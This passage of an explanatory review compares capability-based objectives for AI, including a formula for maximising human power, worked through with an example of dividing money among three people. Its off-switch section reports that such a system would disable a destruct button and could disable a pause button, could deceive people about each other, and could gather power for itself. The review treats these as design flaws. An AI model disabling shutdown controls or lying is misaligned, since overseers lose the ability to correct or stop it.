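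The information in the question largely determined which standard the models used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three of the models. When they knew only their own share, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they also knew what the others had received and how the others valued it, they usually applied the envy test. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. A developer who decides what an assistant is told and asked may therefore be choosing its informational basis without realising it.

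Han and colleagues also trained two smaller models on the human answers. One learned to repeat the most common answer instead of distinguishing fair from unfair divisions, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swaps. The researchers blame the small amount of data, which came mostly from the United States and Canada.

The pirates differ only in how much they value each item, and Han and colleagues say that their design leaves out need, merit and past disadvantage. A description of a participant in Ada's position would list what each hour was worth to her but not that she had to spend 30 of them before she could leave the house.

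## Opportunities as the objective for AI, 2024 to 2026

Some researchers judge AI systems mainly by what the systems enable people to do, and less by how people rate their answers. Some of this work gives guidance to developers, and some of it expresses people's opportunities as a formula that an AI system could maximise.

### Trivial and meaningful benefits

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari 2023; journal version 2024) starts from Sen's model of the capability set and identifies two parts of it, neither of which depends on a person's passing desires. The first contains the ways of living that keep the person above a minimum level of every basic capability, such as those on Nussbaum's list. The second contains the ways of living that are best by the person's own considered values, meaning that no available alternative serves one of their aims better without serving another worse.

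An AI system meaningfully benefits someone if it improves either part. Arranging step-free transport for Ada counts because it raises her above the minimum for mobility, even if she has grown used to staying at home. Polishing a letter for Ben counts only if good letters matter to his plans. Otherwise the benefit is trivial, like that of a smart speaker that saves its owner from reaching for a phone.

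London and Heidari also set two conditions on what a system may do to anyone it affects, including people who never use it. It must not prevent anyone who could live above the minimum from doing so. For each of the best lives available to a person, it must also leave them a life they would consider at least as good. A system may therefore remove options, as long as it meets both conditions.

The minimum does not depend on Ada's wishes, so transport still counts as a benefit even if she has stopped wanting to go out. But the assistant may not force her to go. London and Heidari allow others to override a competent adult's choice only if the person is missing some fact, would choose differently if they knew it, can't be told in time, and would not suffer a disproportionate burden. Their example is someone so absorbed in conversation that they board the wrong train, and a friend pulls them off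 it. Ada knows all the facts, so this exception does not cover her.

To apply the whole model, a system would have to know each person's resources, abilities, social circumstances and considered plans, and somebody would have to set the minimums. London and Heidari say they want to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary and do not intend developers to automate these tests.

### Checking what a system assumes about its users

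The approach Ratti and Graves (2025) propose in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* requires less knowledge of individuals and more knowledge of the circumstances in which groups live. They argue that developers should work out which conversion factors users need to benefit from a system, and then check how the design deals with them.

Ratti and Graves's main case is a widely used American algorithm for predicting patients' health risks, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. The algorithm used health care spending as a stand-in for risk, and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. Ratti and Graves point out that spending indicates need only among people who can get care. The algorithm's data left out the reasons for low spending, much as pooled preferences leave out the reasons for a choice.

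They also imagine a company that uses AI to choose which diabetic patients receive home-delivered meals. If the developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the scheme will fail people in insecure housing. If they use only clean electronic records and discard scanned ones, they may exclude patients from poorly served areas.

In the audit, developers document how they built the system, and software flags the parts of the documentation that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then study these parts and discuss possible changes with the developers. The audit could reveal that a route planner assumes its users can climb stairs. It would not settle whether a developer with a limited budget should fix this before making the planner work in Cleo's language.

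### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system's objective be to increase human power, roughly the number of goals that people are able to attain. A goal is any state of the world that a person might want to bring about, and the system does not try to find out which goals people actually have. It needs a world model that predicts the results of actions and, for each goal, how people who had it would behave, including the mistakes they would make.

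The objective has four stages, in which E stands for the expected value.

| Quantity | Formula | Role of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for one goal | C = 1 once the person attains the goal; until then, C = γ × the expected value of C at the next step | γ, below 1, discounts delay |
| One person's power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, adding over goals | ζ, above 1, favours reliable goals |
| Everyone's power at one time | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), adding over people | ξ, above 0, favours the least powerful |
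| Everyone's power over time | L = −log₂ E[(Σ δ^u × 2^(−ηP))^ρ], adding over future steps u | δ discounts the future; η penalises periods of low power; ρ penalises uncertainty |

The system is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but it does not always choose the one with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

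If Cleo can attain any one of eight goals for certain, her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, with each bit corresponding to a choice between two goals. Goals she can't attain reliably count for less. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural value, a goal she can attain half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0 bits.

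They derive the formula for I from axioms, of which these do most of the work:

- All goals count alike (neutrality), and goals out of reach add nothing.
- If a person's capability for some goal is the same in two situations, its level does not affect how the situations compare.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor does not change any ranking.
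- The power from two unrelated sets of choices adds up.

The second axiom makes power depend on a sum with one term for each goal. The discounting axiom and the preference for reliability together make each term a power of C with an exponent above 1. The last axiom requires the logarithm, because the numbers of options in unrelated choices multiply. Someone who can choose among four meals and three films has twelve possible evenings, and log₂ 12 is log₂ 4 plus log₂ 3. When every goal can be reached with certainty, the formula ranks people by their number of goals, as the counting theorem ranks sets by their number of options. More than one formula for C satisfies its axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

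They assume that P depends only on how much power each person has, not on who has it. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, so that the system concentrates on people who lack power. They also require either that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as an improvement, or that some losses are too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Combined with independence, discounting and additivity, either requirement leads to the same formula, leaving only the value of ξ to choose.

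### Protecting a person's last choice

Suppose k + 1 people have one bit of power each, so that each can choose between two goals. One of them loses this choice, and the other k gain power. The sum inside the formula for P starts at (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Afterwards the person who lost the choice contributes 1 to the sum, and the others add a small positive amount. If k is within this limit, the sum has therefore risen and P has fallen, however much power the others gained.

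Heitzig and Potham (2025) presented an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice against any gain to one other person. It does not protect that choice against gains to two others. If each of them goes from two goals to five while the first person drops from two to one, the sum of reciprocals falls from 1.5 to 1.4, and the system would approve the change. To protect one person against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. Because the value needed depends on how many people the system serves, a value chosen in a test with a few people could permit great sacrifices in a city.

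The formula can also be used to divide the 120 units of money among Ada, Ben and Cleo. Suppose each unit a person has left after paying to get around lets them reach one goal with certainty, and everyone can always reach at least one goal. With ξ = 1, the sum then adds, for each person, 1 divided by the number of goals they can reach.

| Money (Ada / Ben / Cleo) | Goals within reach | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
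| 60 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| 40 / 40 / 40 | 10 / 40 / 40 | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| 30 / 60 / 30 | 1 / 60 / 30 | 1.05 | −0.07 |

The first division is the best possible one for any value of ξ, and it is also the division that equal capability gives. The third, which equalises satisfaction, does very badly because Ada can do nothing after paying for her transport. If η is also 1, one month of the third division counts against L as much as seven months of equal shares, before discounting.

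Ben's tastes and Ada's cheerfulness do not affect any of these numbers. A system with this objective would have no reason to train Ben to like plain answers, since changing his tastes would not increase the number of goals he could attain.

### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a system would behave in some simple situations. If it offers someone a menu in which each option serves a different goal, a longer menu covers more goals but makes mistakes more likely. The best length is about (e^a − 1)/(ζ − 1), where a measures how accurately the person chooses. Someone with a = 3 is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With ζ = 2, the system would offer them 19 options.

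That limit does not serve this person very well. With 19 options, they would get the one they wanted only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with two. The formula accounts for mistakes but not for the effort of reading the menu.

The system would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and lose 1 per cent with each step of delay, it is best to ask once. A person's capability for the goal they have in mind is 0.89 if the system obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to commit in advance to how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

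The system's response to being switched off is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually disable a button for destroying it, because destroying a system that helps someone permanently reduces that person's power. It would leave a pause button working unless it predicted that people would use the button too often or estimated that its help was too valuable. In their numerical example, the system's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, and the system leaves the pause button working only if it predicts that it will be paused for less than about one step in eleven.

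The real threshold could be much lower, because their calculation makes the harm of having little power proportional to 1/power, whereas the objective uses 2^(−power). Ten extra bits of power multiply the number of goals by about a thousand, so with the objective as written, and ξ and η both equal to 1, the system would keep the button only if it expected to be paused less than about one step in a thousand. People most need a pause button when a system is wrong about how much it helps them, but this system uses its own estimate of that help to decide whether they can have one.

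Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small risk that it will break down or become corrupt. This should discourage it from making people depend on it, and might also make it value the buttons more.

Heitzig and Potham concede that the system might give people false beliefs about each other. Suppose Ada's bus runs only if enough people use it, and everybody drives because they expect the others to drive. The system could keep the bus running by falsely telling each person that the others plan to take it. Kazeev and Phan's rule that no improvement in outcomes justifies a lie would forbid this. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts, which would discourage such lies without ruling them out.

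The system might also gain more power than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since the effects happen only when they increase human power as measured by L. This defence depends on L being a good measure, and L can rate people as more powerful because someone has deceived them.

### Which goals, and whose model

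The division of 60, 30 and 30 depends on counting only what people can do after paying to get around. If the model also counts each amount a person could spend at home as a goal, the best division is 50 for Ada and 35 each for the others, the same as when the evaluator counted options.

If the model distinguishes five destinations for every outing but only one way of spending an evening at home, her share rises to about 57. Under the neutrality axiom, all goals count alike, but whoever decides how finely to divide them in effect chooses their weights.

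Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating each possible state of the world as one goal. The weights then depend on how much detail the world model includes. They object to London and Heidari's approach partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. That is true, but people can read and debate such a list much more easily than they can the level of detail in a model.

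Errors in the model can also reverse the result. If the model left out Ada's transport costs, the system would calculate a P of 3.74 for equal shares and 3.58 for shares of 60, 30 and 30, and choose equal shares. Ratti and Graves's question about conversion factors is a good way to look for such errors. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, and call for independent researchers to try to make their approach fail.

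The treatment of population is also odd. If a fourth person joined the other three and all four had 30 goals each, P would fall from 3.32 to 2.91, although nobody had lost anything. Heitzig and Potham say only that population-ethics questions are likely to arise, as they do in welfare theory.

The evidence so far comes from simulations. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a robot and one simulated person shared a small grid in which a locked door separated the person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and was trained only on a measure of the person's power. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a system can be useful without knowing what someone wants, at least when removing one obstacle opens up most of the grid. The experiment did not test how the objective trades one person's power against another's,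 and Heitzig and Potham say tests with real people are still needed.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied how an AI assistant affects people it is not trying to help, using a related measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens later. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The researchers trained assistants to help the user, then checked whether the bystander had less influence than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. On the same grids, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

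The percentages are weak evidence about real homes and offices. But the experiments support adding up everyone's power, as the formula for P does, instead of serving one user at a time.

### Learning what people want

The main alternative is an assistant that starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them from what the person says and does. Heitzig and Potham doubt that this can work reliably, because people's goals change and different goals can explain the same behaviour. But ignoring goals can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an assistant can either guarantee that Ada reaches the clinic, or give her a 50% chance of reaching whichever of ten places she chooses, including the clinic. With ζ = 2, the first option is worth 0 bits and the second 1.3, so a system that ignores her goals would choose the second, which is the wrong choice if she has an appointment at the clinic.

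Heitzig and Potham propose a middle way, in which the system weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. It would then make sure she could get to the clinic if it thought the chance that she wanted to go there was above one in four. How quickly it revises these weights determines how closely it resembles an assistant that serves people's actual goals.

The weights also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose the system again divides the money, and counts what people can do at home as well as outside. Ada's extra money is 30 units multiplied by the share of the weight on her outings. If that share is half, she gets 15 more than the others, or 50 in all. If she stops hoping to go out and the system learns this, the share falls to zero and she gets 40, like everyone else. A system that ignored her goals would still give her 50, but it would do the same if she had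 decided after careful thought that she preferred to stay at home.
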